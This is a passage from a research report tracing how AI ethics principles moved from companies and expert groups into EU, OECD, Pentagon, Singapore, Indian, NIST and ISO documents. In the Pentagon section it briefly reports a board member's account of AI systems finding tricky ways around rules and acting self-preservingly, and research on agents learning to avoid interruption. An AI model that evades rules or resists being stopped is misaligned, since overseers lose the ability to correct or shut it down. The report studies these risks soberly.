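On long-term concerns, the April version kept only a short general passage recommending regular assessment. The examples moved to a footnote, which stated that some members counted strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among such risks, while, in Klöver and Fanta's rendering, "many others consider this unrealistic". The explanation of how a system might lose alignment with human values was gone.

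Klöver and Fanta attribute the pressure here to two academics, not to industry. They report that Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the concerns remained. Neither appears to have replied publicly to this report, so their reasons are uncertain. Smuha, who was in a position to know, gives some support to the idea that the quarrel was not between business and everyone else. She writes that on the most contested points, including artificial general intelligence, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups".

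These disputes offer limited support for the claim that vendors drew regulators' attention away from loss of control and catastrophic risk. There is good testimony that vendors applied pressure in the dispute over red lines, but the list they opposed covered surveillance, scoring people, AI systems that pass as human, and weapons. Of these, only weapons had much to do with catastrophic risk. In the dispute over long-term risks, the group cut a passage about loss of control, but professors, rather than vendors, reportedly forced the cut.

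The professors were arguably close to industry too. EUobserver reports that Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had funding from Google and Microsoft. In a paper on AI principles from his time on the group, he declared money from Google and Facebook. In 2019 he joined a Google advisory council, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders".

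Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto suggested to EUobserver that academics who are critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for the companies' money, so the views of those who do apply become more common in universities and policymaking. Funding could therefore affect which views are common in the group without changing anyone's mind, and this would be very hard to detect in any one member. Floridi also had an intellectual reason for his position. He had written in 2018 that fear and misplaced concerns could lead a society to use AI less than it should. Many academics without company funding also regarded superintelligence as a distraction at the time.

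Company members may have welcomed the cut, and some probably argued for it. But the known facts can be explained without their influence. A group that included Dignum and Floridi but no one from industry might have produced the same footnote.

### What outside lobbying asked for

Critics of the draft, such as the Center for Data Innovation, a research institute in Washington and Brussels that promotes data-driven innovation, wanted the expert group to leave out the long-term concerns. The Center's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* called these concerns "closer to science fiction than science." It quoted the head of a robotics company, who compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, to the chance of someone accidentally building the space station from Lego.

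The institute wanted other parts removed too, including the requirements on transparency and explainability. It argued that people rarely have to explain their own decisions, that some of the most accurate algorithms are hard to explain, and that companies might have to reveal their source code. It opposed a general right to know when one is dealing with a machine, and warned that human review would raise labour costs and push companies toward less accurate systems. It proposed "algorithmic accountability" instead, under which a system's operator checks that the system works as intended and corrects any harm.

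The group kept transparency, explainability, human oversight and the concern about covert AI. Only the institute's request on long-term risks largely succeeded, and members of the group had already been arguing about that subject before the institute wrote.

In its comment, the institute, which is sympathetic to industry, tried to weaken both fairness and transparency. This is also hard to reconcile with the view that companies offered those as safe subjects in place of dangerous ones. The institute even rejected the commercial case for the guidelines, dismissing as "wishful thinking" the idea that users' trust would make Europe competitive. The Commission's vice-president Andrus Ansip later made a similar case in April, when he said that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe", as reported in *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019).

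### The charge of ethics washing

Besides complaining about particular deletions, Metzinger told a conference of university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He called this "ethics washing" and said the EU guidelines were an example. He described them as "strongly industry-dominated", though he also thought they were the best in the world.

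In an April 2019 opinion piece, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that reliable technology would make an unethical company more effective at behaving unethically. Other commenters had raised a similar problem, and the group added a paragraph explaining that "trustworthy" referred to the people and processes around a system as well as the machine.

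Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, think the vagueness of the label "trustworthy AI" was useful. They borrow the philosopher Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a word open enough for groups with conflicting aims to unite behind it. One of their examples is "sustainability", which both supporters and opponents of economic growth can demand. They see the label uniting three groups in the guidelines: lawyers behind "lawful" AI, ethicists behind "ethical" AI and industry behind "robust" AI. From a close reading of the text, they conclude that industry's demands dominate.

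Smuha gives a less political explanation for one part of this scheme. The December draft had only two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. Commenters complained that it confused ethics with law, which might encourage ethics washing. A small legal task force then separated "lawful" from "ethical" to make clear that obeying the law was not optional. Close reading can show whose interests a text serves, but it doesn't reliably show who introduced the wording.

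The charge of delay is easier to check. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would be late, so the guidelines did hold up work on regulation for some months. But the group published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. It called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", and to consider mandatory audits, traceability and checks before use for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Pachl still thought the part on regulation "rather watered-down". The guidelines did not take the place of a law, and within weeks of the recommendations Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised legislation in her first 100 days.

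### From seven requirements to the AI Act

The Commission endorsed the seven requirements on the day the group published them, but it did not simply turn them into a bill. In February 2020 it issued a White Paper that proposed checks on high-risk AI before sale. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the White Paper mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals and was issued without waiting for the group's final results. They called the group's few ethicists "nothing but a fig leaf".

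The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EUobserver counted five of the guidelines' seven requirements in it. The Commission explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were "aspirational principles", too vague for a legal act. That requirement was the only one of the seven with no counterpart in the December list of ten.

The final Act of 2024 lists all seven requirements in recital 27 and credits them to the expert group. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but imposes no duties. The binding duties are in the articles and apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

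| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Place in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, on the quality and handling of data; privacy rests mainly on existing data protection law |
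| Transparency | Article 13, on information for organisations that use a high-risk system; Article 50, on telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article under this name; Article 10 requires checks for bias in data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Recital 27 and voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | No article under this name; duties on documentation, record-keeping and quality management cover part of it |

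The high-risk duties include a detailed article on human oversight but none on fairness, the value that critics most often accuse of crowding out other subjects. Article 14 requires safeguards in proportion to a system's autonomy and mentions a "stop" button, so part of the December draft's "governance of AI autonomy" reached the law. But the article assumes that the system will stop when someone presses the button. Nothing in the high-risk duties covers the problem described in the subsection on long-term risks, a system whose goals might change in ways its designers could not prevent. Some of that subject entered the Act later, through separate rules for general-purpose models.

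The red lines did better in the law than in the guidelines. Article 5 bans certain practices outright, and two of the bans resemble items on Metzinger and Bergmann's list:

- **Scoring of citizens:** The Act forbids anyone to score people by their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The December draft had been concerned mainly with scoring by public authorities, whereas the ban covers companies too.
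- **Identification by face:** Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

The Act addresses AI that hides what it is by requiring that people be informed, so it permits chatbots that identify themselves. Autonomous weapons dropped out because the Act does not apply to military systems. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had noticed that the White Paper omitted these weapons and asked whether the arms industry had intervened. The reason may be more ordinary, since EU member states guard their control of defence and national security.

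The expert group's June 2019 request for binding rules on its "critical concerns" is a documented link between Metzinger's list and the legislation, but it doesn't establish that the list caused the bans. Campaigners such as the digital rights group Access Now, which also had a seat on the expert group, pushed for red lines throughout, and European politicians often cited China's scoring systems as a warning. Company members had apparently kept the words "red lines" out of the voluntary guidelines. Five years later, the EU banned two of the practices on the list, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

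The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties, whose headings industry members had accepted in 2019, do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, largely because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply.

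## How did principle lists reach the OECD and national governments?

While the EU's expert group was arguing over its guidelines, a group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was drafting a shorter list for more countries. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, writes common policy standards for governments. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to gather experts to outline principles for AI. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD's drafting history (2024).

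*Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (AIhub, 2019) reports that the OECD's 36 members and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, adopted the principles on 22 May 2019. The adopted text, which no court enforces, has five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations on national policy.

### Who wrote the OECD principles

Companies had a much smaller share of the seats on the OECD's expert group than on the EU's. Of the 55 people on the OECD's membership list, 33 belonged to the delegations of governments or the European Commission, although some of these were academics. At most eight worked for companies, among them IBM, Microsoft and Google's sister company DeepMind. Jack Clark came from OpenAI, which was still a non-profit.

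The list omits the employers of two business delegates. These employers were probably Google and Facebook, because USCIB, an association of American businesses, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the recommendation. USCIB had a reason to tell its members that their people were influential, and it did not name any phrase or idea that they had contributed. The OECD claims more modestly that the experts' work "informed" the draft, which governments then had to agree on.

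The five principles cover much the same ground as the lists that Microsoft and Google published in 2018.

| OECD principle, 2019 | Nearest Microsoft heading | Nearest Google heading | Included by the OECD but by neither company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Inclusiveness | Social benefit | Protection of natural environments |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Fairness; privacy | Avoiding unfair bias; privacy | Rule of law, democratic values, labour rights |
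| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Explanations and appeals, under accountability | Nothing substantial |
| Robustness, security and safety | Reliability and safety; security | Safety | Traceability of data, processes and decisions |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability to people | Nothing substantial |

The OECD's grouping of these values does not point to either company as the source. Microsoft pairs privacy with security, whereas the OECD put security with safety and privacy with human rights. By 2019 the remaining words were in dozens of documents. The European Commission published its draft guidelines halfway through the expert group's work, and two Commission officials sat on the group, so "trustworthy" and "human-centred" could easily have come from the Commission. The evidence that the OECD borrowed from companies is therefore limited to shared personnel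 and similarities between the principles.

The references to labour rights and democratic values probably did not come from companies. Two members of the group represented trade unions and are a likely source of the reference to labour rights, while the OECD uses the term "democratic values" about itself. The OECD also combined the two rival labels by calling its list "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI".

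The OECD's 2019 principles contained little about loss of control, even though OpenAI and DeepMind both had someone in the discussions. They called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", and for systems to be safe in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, but did not address stopping a system that no longer did what people intended. The OECD added that in May 2024, when it revised the principles so that people could override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaved in undesired ways. Governments could have included such a provision in 2019, and companies were a small minority of the participants, so it is hard to blame the omission on companies alone.

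The same revision shows a company drawing on official wording. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), written by a consultant and four current or former Google employees, praised the OECD for tying its revised AI principles to its older standards on responsible business conduct, and criticised the EU's AI Act for leaving those standards out. Part of the reasoning was commercial, since shared standards would reduce the number of "similar-but-slightly-different" rules that companies must follow.

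### From the OECD to the G20

The clearest borrowing involving the OECD principles was between governments. In June 2019, trade and digital ministers from the G20, a forum of large economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached a set of "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. The ministers acknowledged that these were drawn from the OECD's principles, and the five principles in the two sets match almost word for word.

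The ministers supported the OECD document's five principles but only "took note" of its policy recommendations. Their support mattered because China, India, Russia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not signed the OECD text in May. These countries now supported the same five principles as the United States and Germany, though their governments could disagree a great deal about what "fairness" or "human-centred" required.

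### The Pentagon's off switch

The US Department of Defense received its principles from a board with closer ties to industry. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the work to a 2018 request from the defence secretary. The request reached the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, that July, weeks after Google told its staff it would let its Project Maven contract lapse. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board.

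The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 12 voting members at the 31 October meeting, where the board unanimously approved the principles. They included Schmidt, Milo Medin of Google and Kurt DelBene of Microsoft. The others were mostly scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

The board had spent 15 months consulting people, and it named most of them in the supporting document to its recommendations. Its expert sessions included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, as well as employees of Microsoft, Google and Facebook, a policy adviser from the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civil servants "cross-examined" a draft.

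Staff and board members also mapped the existing lists of AI principles, and they named those of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and the Partnership on AI. This proves that the drafters had read the company lists, but not that they copied anything, because they also read many official and academic lists and considered a set by a United Nations group on autonomous weapons the closest to their own purpose.

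The five headings in the board's *AI Principles* (2019) were responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The drafters explained two of these choices, and neither explanation involves a company. They chose "traceable" to match the OECD principles. They chose "equitable" over "fairness", the most common word on company lists, because American forces do not aim to give an enemy a fair fight. "Equitable" still let them write about unintended bias, for example in software that helps decide which soldiers get promoted. Under "responsible", the board asked people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment". That phrase follows the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

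The board did draw on company practice to explain "traceable". It recommended "datasheets", which record where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, and model cards, which give similar information about a trained model. It cited the paper that proposed datasheets and noted that Microsoft, Google and IBM were running pilot projects. This is the best-documented example of the board borrowing from industry, and what it borrowed was a procedure rather than a value.

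"Governable" had no equivalent on the Microsoft or Google list. The board wanted a system to be able to detect and avoid unintended harm. It also wanted a person or an automatic mechanism to be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that began to escalate a conflict or behave in some other unintended way.

The automatic mechanism matters because a person may be too slow or may not be watching. The board accepted that people cannot be "in the loop" all the time. Medin told reporters that engineers could use separate hardware or a dedicated processor to check that the software never did certain things, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. Such a check does not depend on the software itself working correctly.

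A system that learns from experience may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce the reward it is trained to collect. The board cited research by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford on "safely interruptible" agents, which are learning systems designed not to have that incentive. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, said his own systems found "very tricky ways around the rules" and that some of what they did was "kind of self-preserving". He considered this one of the most dangerous things about them.

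The minutes record that discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'". This discussion may have changed the text of the principle about disengaging systems. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) quoted a version without the words "human or automated", which are in the version the board published. If the board added those words during the meeting, that would explain the difference, but the minutes do not record an addition.

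The board, led by a former head of Google, did not go as far as requiring that people be able to shut down every AI system completely. In a footnote, it pointed out that the department already had weapons without AI that no one could call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". It also referred explicitly to loss of control in its advice to the government, writing that fears of AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable".

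The Department of Defense adopted the five principles in February 2020 and shortened them. In its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, "governable" still includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, but no longer includes the words "human or automated" or the reference to escalation. Officials also changed the aim from avoiding bias to minimising it. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported that Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had taken part in the board's consultation, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". One of her objections was that "appropriate" judgment could mean many things.

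The Pentagon case counts against a simple version of the claim that company vocabulary narrowed what regulators looked at. People from technology companies had more influence here than at the OECD, yet the text they approved dealt more directly with stopping a system that malfunctions. The government made the small cuts afterwards. But any army would want to be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon, so the board's advice does not show what the same people would have proposed for commercial software.

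The department still bases its approach to "Responsible AI" on these principles, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that projects did not always follow the guidelines closely, according to Eisner's (2026) *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

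### Singapore's advisers and its scale of human involvement

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its principles. The framework is voluntary guidance for private companies, written by the data protection commission and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy. In 2018 the government had appointed an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, led by a former attorney-general, V. K. Rajah. Its members included people from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and local firms, as well as consumer advocates.

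The framework rests on two general ideas: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. Accenture had used most of these words in 2017, but so had academics and European officials. An annex compiles principles from other lists and states that the framework does not address all of them. Companies are known to have sat on the council, but no phrase in the framework can be traced to a particular firm. An IMDA manager also sat on the OECD's expert group, so ideas could have moved between Singapore and the OECD in either direction.

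Singapore added a method for deciding how much human oversight a system needs. A company rates how likely the system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then chooses among three arrangements:

- **Human in the loop:** a person makes the final decision, and the AI only gives advice.
- **Human over the loop:** the AI acts while a person monitors it and can take over, much as a driver can ignore a navigation system.
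- **Human out of the loop:** the AI acts without a person's approval, as when an online shop recommends products.

Companies were less specific in their 2018 lists, promising human direction or accountability without explaining when a person had to be present. Debates about autonomous weapons already used a similar scale, with people "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, so Singapore's contribution was to attach such a scale to a risk rating that an ordinary business could use. The method concerns oversight of single decisions and relies on the company's own estimate of harm.

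Companies later took a more formal role in Singapore's work, which also came to cover more subjects. In 2023 IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop tools for testing AI, with Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce among its leading members. In May 2024 the foundation and IMDA issued a new framework for generative AI, which produces text and images. One of the framework's nine parts calls for research on safety and alignment, meaning keeping a model's behaviour in line with human intentions.

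### India's seven principles

India's list is the closest match to a company's. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published *Principles for Responsible AI* in February 2021 and a second paper, on putting them into practice, that August. Its seven principles are:

1. Safety and reliability
2. Equality
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. Privacy and security
5. Transparency
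6. Accountability
7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values

The first six correspond to Microsoft's six, if "equality" stands for fairness. They also include both of Microsoft's pairs, safety with reliability and privacy with security. These pairs are unusual. A survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, which the Pentagon board's supporting document summarises, sorted the principles in many AI documents into common themes. It grouped safety with security and treated privacy separately, as the OECD did.

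This makes Microsoft a plausible source for the Indian list, directly or through another document that had copied Microsoft's. But the only evidence is that a few short headings match, and neither pair is unusual enough to rule out coincidence. NITI Aayog had signed agreements with Google and IBM in 2018, but those were about promoting AI and using it in areas such as farming. Its named partners on responsible AI were instead the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which worked with it on the principles, and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian research institute, which worked with it on a 2022 paper that applied them to facial recognition.

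NITI Aayog justified its principles by citing the Indian constitution, which no company could have done for a worldwide list. The constitution guarantees equality before the law in one article and forbids discrimination based on religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth in the next. That would explain why the Indian list has separate headings for equality and non-discrimination. The seventh principle, that AI should not disturb social harmony, also has no counterpart in Microsoft's or Google's lists.

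### Accenture as "knowledge partner"

The World Economic Forum connects several of these documents. Singapore launched both editions of its framework at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos, in 2019 and 2020, and worked with the Forum's centre on a self-assessment guide to accompany the second edition. More than 60 organisations contributed to the guide. Companies pay to be members or partners of the Forum, so a government that works with it can also hear the views of large firms.

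Consulting firms often do the research for such projects. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a playbook for company and government leaders, lists Accenture as "knowledge partner" to the working group behind it. The group is part of the AI Governance Alliance, which has more than 650 members from business, government, universities and civil society. Accenture's chief responsible AI officer and a member of the Forum's executive committee signed the foreword.

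About half of the advice in the Forum's playbook is for governments. The Forum suggests that they set national goals for responsible AI, favour suppliers with good safeguards when they buy AI, and offer tax incentives or grants. It also recommends publicly recognising companies that do well, citing a seal that Dubai awards to firms after checking their claims about their AI. It lists a lower regulatory burden among the benefits of responsible AI.

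Accenture also supplied the main evidence that governments and companies need such advice. Accenture and Stanford University surveyed 1,500 companies and placed 81% of them in the two lowest of four stages of "responsible AI maturity". Fewer than 1% had reached the top stage. The finding may well be right, but Accenture helped design the scale and sells the services that companies would buy to move up it.

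The playbook is too recent to have influenced the texts of 2019 to 2021. The Forum is a documented partner of Singapore and India in those years, but no available evidence shows that a consulting firm supplied wording through it. This is possible, since Accenture used the label in 2017 and its staff worked with the Forum. The playbook also borrows a lot from governments. Many of its models are official documents, such as Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, Egypt's Charter for Responsible AI and Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. In May 2025 the Forum and the Japanese government held a workshop in Kigali on writing codes of conduct for AI, and the results went into the playbook.

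## How did the vocabulary enter technical standards?

Governments that adopted principles such as transparency and robustness rarely specified how anyone would check an AI system for them. Committees of experts supply that kind of detail in technical standards, where they agree on definitions, tests or working methods. Standards are voluntary, but some laws reward companies that follow them.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

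In the EU, following a technical standard can give a company a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. The Commission first asks a European standards body to write a standard for certain duties in a law. A committee writes a draft, outsiders can comment on it, and national standards bodies vote on the result. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies from then on. A company can comply in some other way, but it then has to show that it meets the duties.

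The European Commission described this procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It added that a draft has no legal effect until the reference appears, and that this had not yet happened for any AI Act standard. The EU's highest court has treated these standards as part of EU law since 2016, although private organisations write them.

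Some American states have taken a weaker approach, giving a legal defence to firms that follow a recognised framework. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a firm that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The law refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, so NIST can change the terms of the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. Colorado included a similar defence in its 2024 AI law and later repealed it.

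### NIST's framework and the comments on its drafts

Congress ordered NIST's framework in a 2020 law, and the agency, which has no power to regulate AI companies, published it in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives trustworthy AI seven characteristics:

1. Valid and reliable
2. Safe
3. Secure and resilient
4. Accountable and transparent
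5. Explainable and interpretable
6. Privacy-enhanced
7. Fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST also divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants would govern by deciding who is responsible for the product's risks and what rules they follow. It would map the risks by working out whom the software will affect and how it could go wrong. It might measure them by testing whether the software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones with the same qualifications. Depending on the result, it would manage them by fixing the software, limiting its use or abandoning it.

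Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit on risk, NIST asks organisations to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. It does not specify, for example, how large a gap in results between older and younger applicants would be too large.

NIST cites sources for most of its definitions, and none of these sources is a company document. It adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms, and took its definitions of reliability, robustness and safety from another international standard. Its seven headings also separate the values that Microsoft pairs, with safety under its own heading and privacy apart from security. Companies could still have influenced NIST indirectly by helping to write the international standards.

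The drafts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are a more direct place to look for company influence. NIST published a concept paper in December 2021, a first draft in March 2022 and a second that August. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about 90 organisations and individuals, including Accenture, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday.

NIST's concept paper had told organisations to consider "catastrophic risks to society" and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". The first draft had no clear equivalent of either point, a change that bears directly on loss of control. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), researchers affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, noticed the omission and asked NIST to restore the passage in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*. GovAI, a research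 centre on AI governance, also wanted more emphasis on catastrophic risks.

No company is known to have asked NIST to remove or replace the passage, so the deletion alone does not show that company vocabulary narrowed the framework. NIST may have cut the passage for length, or because its staff thought the subject too speculative.

Businesses asked for other things. The table compares some of their requests, and some from researchers, with the final framework. ITI is a trade association for technology companies, and BSA is one for software companies.

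| Who asked | Request | Final framework |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Restore the passage on catastrophic risk and alignment | Tells organisations to stop work where catastrophic risks are present; the sentence on alignment did not return to the section they suggested |
| Barrett and colleagues | Reword a claim that the framework responds to new risks "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance" | Those words are gone, but NIST did not use the suggested replacement |
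| GovAI | Add a principle called "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions" | Not among the seven characteristics |
| ITI | Add a "Respond" function for incidents | Still four functions |
| Microsoft | Add an item under "govern" that recommends impact assessments | No item recommends them by name, though one asks teams to document potential impacts |
| BSA | Give executives a role in approving policies and deciding whether high-risk systems go ahead | Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, with no mention of approving policies |

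The Berkeley researchers' comment most closely matches a change in wording. None of the business requests in the table would have steered NIST away from catastrophic risk, and ITI's request would have added material on what to do when a system fails. But these are only a few of the comments, and another company may have had more success.

Even where NIST did what a company wanted, others had often asked for something similar. In April 2022, Microsoft (2022) urged NIST to clarify "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and technology interact. The same month, Barrett and colleagues objected to NIST dividing risks into technical and socio-technical ones. NIST dropped the division and described all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI as socio-technical.

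In the first draft, NIST also singled out fairness, accountability and transparency as "guiding principles". Barrett and colleagues asked why NIST had chosen these three and left out others, such as the EU's "human agency and oversight". The three came from academics, so their presence is weak evidence that NIST borrowed from companies. In the final version NIST merged them into its longer list, but human oversight still has no heading of its own. It appears mainly under "safe", where NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that behaves unexpectedly.

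### The ISO and IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee known as SC 42. Three of its documents matter most here:

- **TR 24028 (2020)** is a technical report on trustworthiness. It surveys ways to make AI transparent, explainable and controllable, and sets no requirements.
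- **22989 (2022)** defines terms. It includes "controllability", which means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in how a system works.
- **42001 (2023)** contains requirements for a management system, the policies and routines through which an organisation handles AI. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers the company's routines and doesn't show that any particular product is safe.

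Company employees did much of the editing of AI standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found listed editors for seven ISO/IEC standards relevant to the EU's work. Six of the editors were company representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001, and a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. Editors can influence wording, but the committee has to agree to it. The working drafts are not public, so outsiders can't compare them with company documents to see whether the wording came from there.

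The most disputed word in these standards is "risk". ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Someone who had worked on both the international and the European standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would let firms "balance off profit against human rights". The definition suited AI vendors, but they did not invent it; ISO had adopted it by 2009 for organisations of every kind. NIST adapted ISO's definition but added that harm can fall on individuals, communities, society and the planet.

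### Who writes the European standards

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the AI Act's standards. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In 2023 the Commission sent it a formal request covering ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission had taken these from its proposed law, so company members did not choose the committee's main subjects, although they could influence what the standards required on each one.

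CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of their committee JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned it on their profiles, and added people whom others had described as members. It found 143 people this way.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
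| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or unclassified | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. The Chinese firm Huawei also had four.

The list was incomplete, since the Commission said the committee had more than 200 members, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every claim of membership. It saw no reason to expect bias in who reported being a member. But consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee, so a LinkedIn search may overrepresent them.

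A March 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness gave nearly the opposite result. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be compatible if some of the independents were self-employed consultants. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had itself conceded an industry majority in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), calling it "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

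Headcounts may also understate the influence of large firms, because votes belong to national delegations and a multinational can join the standards bodies of several countries. One expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though a leader has to present the position agreed by the national body. Other interests hold some important posts. An association of small businesses runs the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group.

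The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of members. CEN and CENELEC did respond to the Ombudsman, in an annex to the Commission's reply. They cited internal rules that keep working documents inside the standards bodies, and said they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website and a newsletter. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people in member countries also have the right to comment on drafts without belonging to a national standards body.

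In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's supervision of this process. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, issued her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), on 25 November. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

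### How company practice can define a legal duty

Legal endogeneity occurs when the organisations that a law regulates end up defining what it means. The American legal scholar Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying employment discrimination. Employers responded to vague civil rights laws with written policies and complaint procedures, and judges gradually came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate.

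The AI Act's transparency rule is vague enough for the same thing to happen. Article 13 requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" for high-risk systems. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 doesn't settle what is appropriate, because it describes transparency as making "appropriate information" available to "relevant stakeholders". NIST recommends "appropriate levels of information" and adds that organisations should consider the need to protect proprietary information.

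Suppose a company selling recruitment software already gives customers a two-page model card. The card gives the software's overall accuracy but not how often it wrongly rejects older applicants, which the company considers confidential. Its competitors publish similar cards, and consultants start recommending the format as good practice.

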